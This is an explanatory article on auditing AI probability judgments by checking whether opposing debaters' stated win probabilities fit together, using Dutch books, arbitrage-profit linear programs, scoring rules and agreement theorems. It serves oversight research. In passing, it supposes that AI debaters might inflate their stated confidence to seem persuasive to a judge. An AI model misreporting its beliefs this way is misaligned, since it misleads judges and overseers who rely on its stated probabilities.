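# Auditing AI probability judgments by checking whether opposing parties' probabilities fit together

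## What is being checked, and why check it without outcomes?

An AI system that argues one side of a dispute can also state a probability that its side will win. If a second system does the same for the other side, an auditor can add the two probabilities and compare the total with 100%, because only one side can win. The auditor can do this before anyone knows the result and without any view about who ought to win. This way, an auditor can look for errors in probability judgments using only the judgments and the laws of probability.

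Suppose two AI debaters argue for and against a motion, and a judge must then name exactly one winner. Before the verdict, each debater says it has a 75% chance of winning. These probabilities add up to 150%, but they should add up to 100% because exactly one debater will win. The *sum gap* is the sum of the two opponents' stated probabilities minus one, which here is 0.5. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports similar confidence on both sides when language models debated policy motions.

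Over 100 such debates, A's probabilities add up to about 75 wins for A and B's add up to about 75 wins for B, but there are only 100 wins to share. However the judge decides, at least one debater has overestimated its record on that set of debates, though the combined total doesn't show which one. In a single debate, probabilities that add up to more than 100% may not even show a mistake, since A and B could have different evidence that makes 75% a reasonable estimate for each.

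Winning a debate and being right are also different events. A debater may reasonably give itself a 75% chance of persuading a judge of something false. An auditor therefore has to specify the event first, then ask each side for the probability of that event or its exact opposite.

### The basic terms

A *stated probability* is the number a system reports when someone asks how likely an event is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), or from 0% to 100%. If a system gives A a 75% chance of winning, that implies 75 cents would be a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if A wins. The reported number may not match anything in the system's internal computation.

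Two events are *complementary* when exactly one of them must happen. Under any one probability distribution, their probabilities sum to 1, so if one has a 75% chance, the other has a 25% chance. Two teams' wins are not complementary if the match can end in a draw. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments at the University of York in which entrants give probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss in each match. If a draw has a 20% chance, the two teams' chances of winning should sum to 80%.

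A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* when a single probability distribution could produce them all. A forecaster who gives 30% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain is incoherent, because no distribution gives complementary events a total of 90%. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a 2026 study of probability judgments by language models, includes two other constraints that coherence imposes. An event must keep its probability when it is described differently, and it must not be more probable than a wider event that contains it. Giving 20% to heavy snow and 15% to any snow breaks the second constraint.

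Coherence is useful for an audit because checking it requires no outcomes. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) sets out the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that stated probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can build a Dutch book against them. A Dutch book is a set of bets at those probabilities that loses money for whoever stated them, whatever happens. An auditor can test for coherence using the stated numbers and the logical relations between the events. But coherent beliefs can still be terrible, as Andrews points out. In *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives the example of a system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question, which would be perfectly consistent and useless.

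*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If A states a 75% chance of winning before each of 20 debates, good calibration means A wins about 15. Measuring calibration requires many outcomes, and the result can still mislead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave that will elect one of 100 cardinals pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five front-runners is elected, a rate of 20% against a forecast of 10%, so the better-informed forecaster is worse calibrated. Its probabilities are also slightly incoherent, because they add up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

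The *Brier score* does favour the better-informed forecaster. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In the conclave, the flat forecast scores about 0.0099 and the discerning one about 0.0085. A debater who states a 75% chance of winning scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 after a win and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 after a loss.

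In the opening case, one debater will win and the other will lose, so their average Brier score will be 0.3125 whichever way the verdict goes. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have averaged if both had said 50%, and an auditor knows this before the judge decides.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true belief. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if no other report does as well. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% or 50% gives 0.25, which is worse. Plain accuracy is not strictly proper because it counts any forecast of at least 50% as a "yes", so 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

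Even a proper scoring rule does not guarantee honest forecasts when only the top scorer wins a prize. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who faces many questions about American politics in 2025, with the presidential election at even odds. An honest forecaster would average over both election results. Answering as if one result were certain gives a better chance of finishing first, but fails badly half the time.

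### When there is no outcome to score

Long-term policy decisions depend on events decades away, so waiting for outcomes can take too long. Even short-term outcomes accumulate slowly. The Good Judgment Project, a human forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 questions in four years, according to FutureSearch. Halving the difference between two forecasters roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart. On FutureSearch's test, 1,430 resolved questions were not enough to distinguish the four AI agents ranked just behind the leader. To avoid the delay, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,000 coherence checks that anyone can score immediately, on questions that resolve in 2028.

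Counterfactual questions never resolve. Two debaters might dispute whether a different election result would have led to a stronger economy, but only one result happened. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, cannot settle such questions because they can pay out only on what people can observe. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have found a partial way round the problem in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows. How far results from a game carry over to real economies is an open question.

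In other cases the event happens or doesn't, but nobody can say which. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gives the example of a forecast about a "significant number" of something. If the forecast is true on one reasonable reading of that phrase and false on another, it has no clear truth value. Long-range forecasts are especially hard to phrase precisely.

Debates add a further difficulty because a judge decides the outcome. The verdict settles who won, but it settles who was right only if the judge is reliable, and people tend to turn to debate when they cannot easily evaluate the answer themselves. If the judge is a language model that favours an assertive style, a debater's score against the judge's verdicts measures how well the debater predicts that bias. Ordinary forecasting has a milder version of this problem. Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, has repeatedly settled questions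 wrongly or controversially, and Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% where an AI search tool determined the outcomes. Adding A's 75% to B's 75% to check whether they fit together requires no verdict.

### Why past questions are an imperfect substitute

Researchers who cannot wait for events to happen usually use *backtesting*. They give a system a past date, ask it about events after that date, and score the answers immediately. The score is meaningful only if the system has no information from after that date, but such information reaches it in several ways.

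One route is training, because language models learn from text that often describes the events in question. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' written explanations into single claims, weighted each claim by its effect on the prediction, and measured the share of the weight resting on facts that became public only after the date from which the model was supposed to be predicting. With an instruction to respect that date and no access to search, the share on questions that had resolved before the models' training ended was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions that resolved after training, it was 0.6% and 0.2%. These figures are probably too low, since a model can use a remembered outcome without writing it down. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, cite earlier studies in which telling a model to ignore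 known outcomes did not reliably restore its earlier state of knowledge.

Developers do publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. A 2024 version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and professed no knowledge of a Biden–Xi meeting that November. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date and place. (They add that it could have guessed, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October.)

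Search is a larger source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the question opened, and for 41%, a page gave away the answer. The text of one 2016 article on North Korean missiles contained no later information, but a "related articles" box beside it reported a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions where a page gave away the answer, a model's Brier score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with pages that contained major later information or the answer. The team chose those questions for their leaks, so the average inflation across all backtests is likely smaller.

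The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question posed in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have resolved yet. They also point out that many test questions come from public forecasting sites, so a model may find and copy the human forecasts it is supposed to match.

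Better engineering removes much of this leakage. Ma and colleagues combined date limits with a second model that screens search results before the forecaster reads them, and an audit found leakage in only 1.37% of the remaining results. Their method still relies on published training cutoff dates. No filter is enough for distant horizons because, as FutureSearch explains, a ten-year question with a known answer has a forecast date ten years in the past, and every current model has learned about the decade since.

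### Three different checks

Comparing forecasts with outcomes measures accuracy and calibration, and AI systems now do well on this test. Alexander said in November 2026 that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about future events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant.

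An auditor can test a single model's coherence by asking it several logically related questions and looking for contradictions among the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 50% to Trump winning an election and 70% to someone else winning it. Most research on AI coherence takes this approach. *Latent Coherence* (2026), for example, found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. However, FutureSearch finds that the strongest agents rarely fail basic tests, such as whether their probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to one.

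The audit checks whether two opponents' probabilities fit together, and they may not even when each opponent is self-consistent. Debater A can state 75% for itself and 25% for B, while B states 75% for itself and 25% for A. Each is coherent alone, but their stated chances of winning total 150%. That total may not be an error. Andrews recommends giving a model one fixed role for each batch of questions and testing coherence only within that role, because it is unclear whether probabilities should agree across roles. Opposing debaters have different roles by design, and they may also have different evidence.

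## How is incoherence turned into a number?

The sum gap is easy to compute, but it works only for complementary events and treats every ten-point gap alike. Researchers have built more general scores, most of which measure how much money a bettor could extract from the stated probabilities. The arithmetic is the same whether the probabilities come from one forecaster or two opponents. Whether two opponents' probabilities ought to be coherent with each other is a separate question.

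### A bet against both debaters

Suppose debaters A and B each state a 75% chance of winning and will trade at that price. An outsider sells each of them a 75-cent ticket that pays $1 if that debater wins. The outsider collects $1.50, pays $1 to the winner and keeps 50 cents whatever the judge decides. If the debaters had each said 40%, the outsider would buy the tickets from them instead, paying 80 cents for a guaranteed dollar.

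The winner gains 25 cents and the loser loses 75 cents, so together they lose 50 cents whoever wins. This is a Dutch book against the pair, although neither debater is certain to lose on its own.

By de Finetti's theorem, stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists. If they are coherent, a single distribution produces them all, and under that distribution every bet priced at those probabilities has an expected profit of zero. Any combination of such bets does too, so it cannot make money in every outcome. For the converse, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a Dutch book for each rule of probability that a forecaster might break. For example, if two events cannot both happen and the price of "one or the other" is below the sum of their separate prices, the bettor sells the two separate tickets and buys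 the combined one.

Philosophers dispute what a Dutch book proves about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, and that reversing the bets would guarantee them a gain. For example, an outsider who bought both tickets from them at 75 cents each would pay $1.50 to receive $1. These objections matter less to an audit, which uses the bets only to measure incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat the profit as a measure because nobody can trade with the models they test.

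The calculation assumes that each debater would buy or sell a bet at the same price. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) also covers forecasters who quote a lower price for buying than for selling. Two such opponents are open to a Dutch book only if their buying prices total more than one or their selling prices total less than one. If each debater puts its chance of winning between 40% and 80%, no Dutch book exists, even though the midpoints total 120%.

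### Profit per unit staked

The outsider's 50 cents depends on the size of the tickets, and with $100 tickets it would be $50. A useful score needs a fixed scale, so Andrews and Sarkar limit the bettor's total stake to one unit, where the stake on a ticket is the amount it pays.

Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on it, positive for buying and negative for selling. List the possible outcomes in enough detail to settle every event, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor's profit in outcome j is Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The *arbitrage profit* is the largest amount t that the bettor can guarantee:

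maximise t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The bettor's best strategy against the two debaters is to sell each of them half a ticket. The bettor collects 0.75, pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.25.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second problem with the same answer. Here the dual is to find the coherent probabilities that make the largest single correction as small as possible. The proof takes a few steps:

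1. Imagine an adversary who picks a probability distribution over outcomes in order to minimise the bettor's expected profit. Choosing a distribution is no more powerful than choosing the worst outcome, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest value.
2. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, allows the bettor and the adversary to move in either order without changing the result.
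3. If the adversary moves first and gives event i probability qᵢ, the bettor's best reply is to stake everything on the event where qᵢ and pᵢ differ most. The expected profit is that difference.
4. The adversary therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest difference as small as possible.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives essentially the same proof and credits the result to earlier work.

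Suppose two opponents, A and B, state probabilities p and q for their own victories. Any coherent pair has the form r and 1 − r, so the corrections are p − r and q − (1 − r), which always add up to the sum gap, p + q − 1. The larger correction is smallest when the two are equal, so the dual gives an arbitrage profit of half the absolute sum gap. If two debaters each state 75%, the profit is 0.25 and the nearest coherent pair is 50% and 50%.

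With more events, the same discrepancy requires a smaller correction to each probability. In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a language model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges for a stock's return, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, a discrepancy of 0.0334. Dividing it among the three probabilities gives an arbitrage profit of about 0.011, whereas a sum gap of the same size between two opponents would give 0.017.

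Other ways of fixing the scale give different numbers for the same two debaters, so a published incoherence score means little without its scale. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) caps each bet at one unit instead of capping the total. The guaranteed profit then equals the sum of the corrections, which for a pair is the full gap of 0.5. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the guaranteed profit by the money one side puts up. The debaters put up $1.50, so their rate of loss is one third. The outsider puts up the remaining 50 cents of the two one-dollar prizes, so its rate of profit is 100%.

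### Why equal gaps can get different scores

If one pair of opponents is given probabilities of 50% and 60%, and another 89% and 1%, the totals are 110% and 90%, and the arbitrage profit is 0.05 for both. Paleka and colleagues find it counterintuitive for many uses to treat the two pairs equally. Correcting 1% to 6% multiplies that probability by six, while correcting 60% to 55% is a modest change.

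Their alternative score also measures a bettor's guaranteed profit, but against a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. If the bettor moves an event's price from x to y, it earns log y − log x if the event happens and log(1 − y) − log(1 − x) if it doesn't. This keeps the profit finite in most cases without a cap on stakes. (At fixed prices and with no cap, a bettor with a Dutch book could make unlimited money.)

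Against two opponents, the bettor moves the prices p and q to a coherent pair, r and 1 − r. Its profit is then:

- 2 log r − log p − log(1 − q) if A wins
- 2 log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) − log q if B wins

Raising r increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. Solving for r and substituting it back gives the score, with natural logarithms:

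V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

For 50% and 60%, the square roots sum to 0.447 + 0.548 = 0.995, so V is about 0.010. For 89% and 1%, the sum is 0.939 + 0.033 = 0.972, and V is about 0.057. For the debaters at 75% each, the sum is 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866, and V is about 0.288.

An approximation from Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, shows where the difference comes from. They study a distance measure that equals V for a pair, and when the sum gap is small it is roughly

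(p + q − 1)² / (1 − (p − q)²).

The numerator is 0.01 for both ten-point gaps. The denominator is 0.99 for 50% and 60% but only 0.23 for 89% and 1%, because it shrinks as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. Because the gap is squared, doubling a small gap roughly quadruples the score.

V's sensitivity to extremes becomes a problem when both debaters say they are certain to win, because V is then infinite, while the arbitrage profit is just 0.5. One such debate would make the average V over hundreds of debates infinite, so an auditor who uses V has to limit how close to certainty a stated probability can go.

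### How large a gap is more than noise?

A forecaster may answer the same question slightly differently each time. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is no reason to discard it. They therefore count a check as failed only if V is at least 0.01, roughly the score for 50% and 60%. Because V is more sensitive near 0% and 100%, a smaller gap can fail the check there. If two opponents' probabilities total 105%, they pass at 50% and 55%, where V is about 0.003, but fail at 97% and 8%, where it is about 0.013.

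Their second score, the *frequentist metric*, treats noise more directly. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the world n times and reports how often an event happens. If the event's true probability is T, the report has a variance of T(1 − T)/n. When two such reports concern complementary events and their errors are independent, the sum gap averages zero, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The metric compares the actual gap with this expected noise, using the stated probabilities in place of the unknown true ones:

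v = |p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))

A small added constant prevents division by zero. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold at 0.129, which corresponds to a 99% confidence test with n = 400. They chose that n to give the two metrics similar thresholds in simple cases.

| Stated chances (A, B) | Sum gap | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic metric V | Frequentist metric v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
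| 50%, 60% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 89%, 1% | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.30 |
| 75%, 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.288 | 0.82 |

All three pairs fail both tests, but the first would pass with a slightly more lenient threshold. The debaters at 75% would fail even with n = 25, where the threshold rises to about 0.52.

The value n = 400 sets how strict the test is, and Paleka and colleagues did not estimate it from any model's actual noise. An auditor could measure that noise by repeating each question. When Andrews and Sarkar did this with GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of its answers were identical across five runs, so random variation explained little of that model's incoherence with itself. Rounding can also cause harmless gaps. If both opponents round to the nearest whole percentage, that alone can produce an arbitrage profit of up to 0.005.

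### Incoherence as a guaranteed loss of accuracy

De Finetti also gave an argument for coherence that uses squared error instead of betting. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that both arguments lead to the same concept of coherence.

If two opposing debaters each give themselves a 75% chance of winning, their squared errors add up to 0.625 whoever wins, which is twice their average Brier score. Moving both to 50% lowers the total by 0.125, to 0.5.

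The reason is visible in a plot with A's stated probability on one axis and B's on the other. The two possible results are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The debaters' pair, (0.75, 0.75), is off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the debaters' pair to either result is the squared distance to that nearest point, 0.125, plus the squared distance from there to the result, 0.5. Moving to the nearest point removes the first part whichever result occurs. For any two opponents, that part is half the square of the sum gap.

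Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a more general result. For any continuous proper scoring rule that adds up scores over events, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome, and no coherent forecast does. Their proof uses the same idea, with a different notion of distance for each scoring rule. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later work that reaches the same conclusion without requiring scores to add up over events.

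For two opponents, the logarithmic metric is also a guaranteed gain in accuracy. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Whichever side is right, the debaters' total penalty is 1.674 if they are at 75% each and 1.386 if they are at 50% each, and the difference of 0.288 equals V.

The correction reduces the pair's combined error, but it can increase one debater's error. If A wins, moving both forecasts from 75% to 50% raises A's squared error from 0.0625 to 0.25 and lowers B's from 0.5625 to 0.25. The nearest coherent pair may also be a poor forecast. If A nearly always beats B, 95% for A and 5% for B would be far better than 50% each, but this can't be inferred from the two original numbers. Experiments are needed to determine whether more coherent forecasters are also more accurate.

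### The score depends on the questions

An auditor can find incoherence only among the events it asks about. Suppose A gives itself a 60% chance of winning a football match and B gives itself 30%. These probabilities fit together if a draw has a 10% chance. If the auditor also asks B about a draw and B says 25%, the three probabilities total 115% and the arbitrage profit rises from zero to 0.05. B's own answers are still coherent, since they leave A a 45% chance of winning.

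Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding events can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. When they tested GPT-OSS-120B's coherence with itself on pairs of stocks, adding questions about what both stocks would do on the same day raised the average profit by 0.0024.

Asking about everything soon becomes impractical because each new event can double the number of possible outcomes. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a large set of logically connected claims for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Small groups of claims are still easy to check, and a debate with one winner has only two outcomes.

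If an auditor puts 100 unrelated debates into one linear program, the bettor will stake everything on the most incoherent one, and the result won't reflect the other 99. The auditor can avoid this by calculating the arbitrage profit of each debate separately and averaging the results. De Bona and Staffel's measure adds up all the corrections, so it grows with the number of questions. If the auditor also asks each debater for its chance of losing, and both answer 25%, the measure doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the arbitrage profit stays at 0.25. Scores are comparable between pairs of opponents only if every pair answers the same set of questions.

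## When must two opponents' probabilities add up to one?

Two opponents' probabilities for a single contest must add up to one only under strict conditions, which honest opponents often don't meet. Over many contests, their sum must average one under much weaker conditions, so a set of contests can reveal errors that a single contest can't.

### In a single contest

The total must be 100% if four conditions hold:

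1. The two events are complementary, so exactly one of them will happen.
2. The opponents have a *common prior*, which means they share a probability distribution before either receives its own information.
3. They have the same information.
4. Each reports the probability it believes.

Two opponents who start from the same distribution and update correctly on the same evidence arrive at the same probability, x, that A will win. B's chance of winning is then 1 − x, so honest reports add up to one. If all four conditions hold and the total is not one, at least one opponent has reasoned badly. The total can differ from one without either opponent making a mistake if any condition fails.

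The first condition can fail because of small differences in wording. Suppose debaters A and B agree that their debate has a 20% chance of ending without a verdict. A gives itself a 60% chance of winning if there is a verdict, while B gives itself a 32% chance of winning, taking into account that there may be no verdict. Their numbers add up to 92%, but they agree, because A's estimate leaves B a 40% chance of winning if there is a verdict, and 40% of 80% is 32%.

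Suppose two sides with different priors read the same transcript and agree that it favours A by two to one. A started at even odds, so it now gives itself a 67% chance. B started out giving itself 75%, or odds of three to one. The transcript cuts those odds to three to two, so B now gives itself 60%. The two probabilities add up to 127%, even though both sides updated correctly on the same evidence.

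Different information has a similar effect. Imagine three equally common kinds of debate. In the first A's case has a fatal flaw, in the second B's does, and in the third neither does. A side with a flaw always loses, and if neither has one, each side wins half the time. Each debater can see only its own case.

A debater that finds a flaw in its own case gives itself a 0% chance of winning. A debater that finds none knows that its opponent's case has a flaw half the time. It is certain to win if the opponent has a flaw, and otherwise the debate is a coin toss, so its chance of winning is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. When neither side has a flaw, both give themselves a 75% chance and the total is 150%, even though both have reasoned perfectly.

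Finally, debaters may not report what they believe. If the judge can see their stated confidence, two debaters who privately think their chances are even might both say 75% to seem persuasive.

Two copies of the same language model that read the same transcript seem to have nearly the same prior and information. But any notes or arguments that one copy keeps to itself are private information.

The four conditions guarantee a total of one, but the total can also be one when they don't all hold. Errors can cancel, as when A is 20 points too high and B is 20 points too low. Opponents with different priors can also agree. In an example from *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026), the world is in one of four possible states, a, b, c or d. Alice at first divides her probability equally between a and b, while Bob divides his equally between c and d. If both learn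 that the state is a or b, they both put the chance of a at 50%, because Bob would also divide his probability equally between a and b if his first view proved wrong.

In the debates where neither side has a flaw, an outsider can still make a Dutch book against the pair by selling each debater a ticket on itself. This works because each debater lacks something the other knows. It doesn't show that either is irrational, since each pays a fair price given its own evidence. De Finetti's theorem applies to a single agent's probabilities, which is why Andrews cautions that coherence should be tested within one role and not across roles.

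### The average over many contests

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the chances that A and B give themselves in contest i, and let Wᵢ be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The sum gap can be split into two parts:

aᵢ + bᵢ − 1 = (aᵢ − Wᵢ) + (bᵢ − (1 − Wᵢ))

Averaged over all the contests, the sum gap equals A's average overestimate plus B's, where a party's average overestimate is its mean stated chance minus its win rate. If each party's mean stated chance equals its win rate, both overestimates are zero and the totals average exactly one.

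If two opponents are both calibrated and exactly one of them wins each contest, their stated chances of winning must add up to 100% on average, whatever private information they have and even if they don't share a common prior. A calibrated party wins 75% of the contests where it gives itself a 75% chance, 40% of those where it gives itself 40%, and so on, so its average stated chance equals its win rate, and the two win rates add up to 100%. If the totals average 150%, at least one party overestimates its chances by an average of 25 points or more.

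The debates with fatal flaws satisfy the rule because their totals of 150%, 75% and 75% average 100%. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, which it credits to earlier work. The example involves two forecasters of the same event, but it also works for opponents. Each side's stated chance of winning is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, regardless of the other's, and the side with the higher number always wins. When A says 70%, B's number is lower 70% of the time, so A wins 70% of the time. The same reasoning applies to any other number and to B, so both sides are perfectly calibrated. Individual totals range from 0% to 200%, but they average 100%.

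In a finite sample, the average total for two honest parties will differ from 100% by chance, because luck affects what information they receive. Arieli and colleagues prove that if two forecasters share a prior probability p for an event, the mean squared difference between their updated probabilities is at most p(1 − p). For opponents, that difference is the sum gap, because B's probability that A wins is one minus B's probability of winning. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the sum gap has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Over 100 independent contests, the average gap has a standard deviation of at most 0.05, so luck would be a poor explanation for an average total well above 110%.

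The rule can fail when an audit includes only some of the contests. Suppose any debater that finds a fatal flaw in its case withdraws, and the auditor sees only the debates that go ahead. In those debates, each side claims a 75% chance of winning, so every total is 150%, but each side wins only half the time. The debaters are calibrated over all the debates they prepared for, but not over the ones that took place.

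An auditor can create the same problem by selecting contests by their stated probabilities. If the auditor keeps only the debates in which A says 75%, B's stated probabilities average 37.5%, so the average total is 112.5%. B wins only 25% of those debates, so it looks overconfident when it isn't. Selecting by something both sides already knew, such as the topic, doesn't cause this bias if they are honest and share a prior, because both have already taken it into account.

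### What opponents learn from each other's numbers

If debaters with flaws always withdraw and everyone knows it, A can infer from the debate going ahead that B has no flaw. So A should lower its probability of winning from 75% to 50%, and B should do the same. Their probabilities then add up to one, even though neither has seen the other's case.

The economist Robert Aumann proved a general version of this, his agreement theorem, in 1976. He showed that two parties with a common prior must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are *common knowledge*. This means that each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. If two opponents meet these conditions and each states their own chance of winning, the two numbers must add up to one.

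Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, give an equivalent definition that avoids the endless chain. A fact is common knowledge in a set of situations if the fact holds throughout the set and both parties can always tell when they are in it. With this definition, the proof is short:

1. Suppose it is common knowledge that A and B each give themselves a 75% chance. Let S be the set of situations where this holds, which both can recognise.
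2. A says 75% everywhere in S, whatever else it has learned. Under the common prior, A's overall chance of winning in S is an average of those probabilities, so it is 75%.
3. B gives A a 25% chance everywhere in S. By the same reasoning, A's overall chance in S is 25%.
4. The common prior can't give one event two different probabilities, so no such S exists.

In the debates with fatal flaws, the debaters' numbers are not common knowledge at first. A debater that gives 75% doesn't know whether its opponent gave 75% or 0%. If they announce their numbers to each other, each learns whether the other has a flaw, and after one exchange their probabilities add up to 100%.

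Other cases take longer, since each party can learn a little more from each revised number. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes a 2005 result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that, with probability at least 1 − δ, two parties' estimates come within ε of each other after a number of messages proportional to 1/(ε²δ), no matter how complex their prior is. For a gap of at most ten percentage points with 90% probability, 1/(ε²δ) is 1,000, which must still be multiplied by a constant.

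Communication can also be noisy, so neither party is ever quite certain what the other knows. Pawlowitsch and colleagues allow for this with two error rates. One measures how imprecisely the parties can recognise the set of situations, and the other how often the fact fails to hold within it. They prove that if both rates are small, the parties' probabilities must be close.

Two parties can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose A sees one coin toss, B sees another, and A wins if the coins match. Both give A a 50% chance of winning, and they can repeat this forever without learning anything, although together they know who has won. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) cites two papers on when agreement leads to the same probability as sharing all the evidence. It also describes newer agreement theorems that replace the assumption of perfect Bayesian reasoning with calibration conditions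 that an algorithm can meet.

The same reasoning applies to betting. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a no-trade theorem, which shows that risk-averse parties with a common prior cannot profit in equilibrium by trading on their different information. An offer to bet is evidence about what the other side knows, and a party that takes this into account loses its reason to accept.

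Arieli and colleagues turn this into a test by imagining a mediator who trades with each party at a price set by that party's stated probability. The mediator must choose each trade from that probability alone. Suppose the mediator sells a ticket for 75 cents to every debater who says 75%. The ticket pays $1 if that debater wins. Over three debates, one of each kind, the mediator sells four tickets for $3 and pays out $3, because every winner has a ticket. It gains 50 cents when neither side has a flaw and loses 25 cents in each of the other two debates.

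The outsider made a Dutch book profit by selling bets only when both debaters said 75%. That requires comparing the two numbers, which neither debater can do. If the debaters knew that the outsider made offers only when both had said 75%, an offer would give them reason to lower their probabilities to 50%.

### Which patterns of disagreement are possible?

A record of many contests shows how often each pair of stated probabilities occurs. This pattern is *feasible* if a common prior and some private information for each side could have produced it. Arieli and colleagues prove that a pattern is feasible exactly when no mediator of the kind just described can expect a profit whatever the outcomes.

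For two parties, the statisticians Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera had already found an exact test in 1995. They wrote it for two experts who forecast the same event. For opponents a and b, who state their own chances of winning, it has two parts. The average total must be one, and for every set S of numbers that A might state and every set T that B might state,

E[a · 1(a ∈ S)] + E[b · 1(b ∈ T)] ≤ P(a ∈ S or b ∈ T)

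The first term on the left is the share of all contests that A expects to win while stating a number in S, and the second is the same for B and T. The right side is the share of contests in which A states a number in S, B states one in T, or both. Each contest has only one winner, so the claimed wins can't exceed the contests available. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera also proved the harder result that any pattern that passes every one of these checks is feasible.

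Some patterns satisfy the average rule but fail this test. Suppose that in 100 debates each side says 75% half the time and 25% the other half. Their probabilities add up to 100% in 40 debates, 150% in 30 and 50% in 30, so the average total is 100%. If both sides are calibrated, each should win 37.5 of the 50 debates in which it says 75%, which makes 75 wins. But at least one side says 75% in only 70 debates, and each debate has only one winner, so at least one side must be miscalibrated.

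Arieli and colleagues work out the limit for parties like these. If each side states r half the time and 1 − r the other half, the two probabilities must add up to 100% in at least a fraction 2r − 1 of debates. With 75% and 25%, that is at least half of the debates. With 90% and 10%, it is at least four fifths, because better-informed parties can disagree less often.

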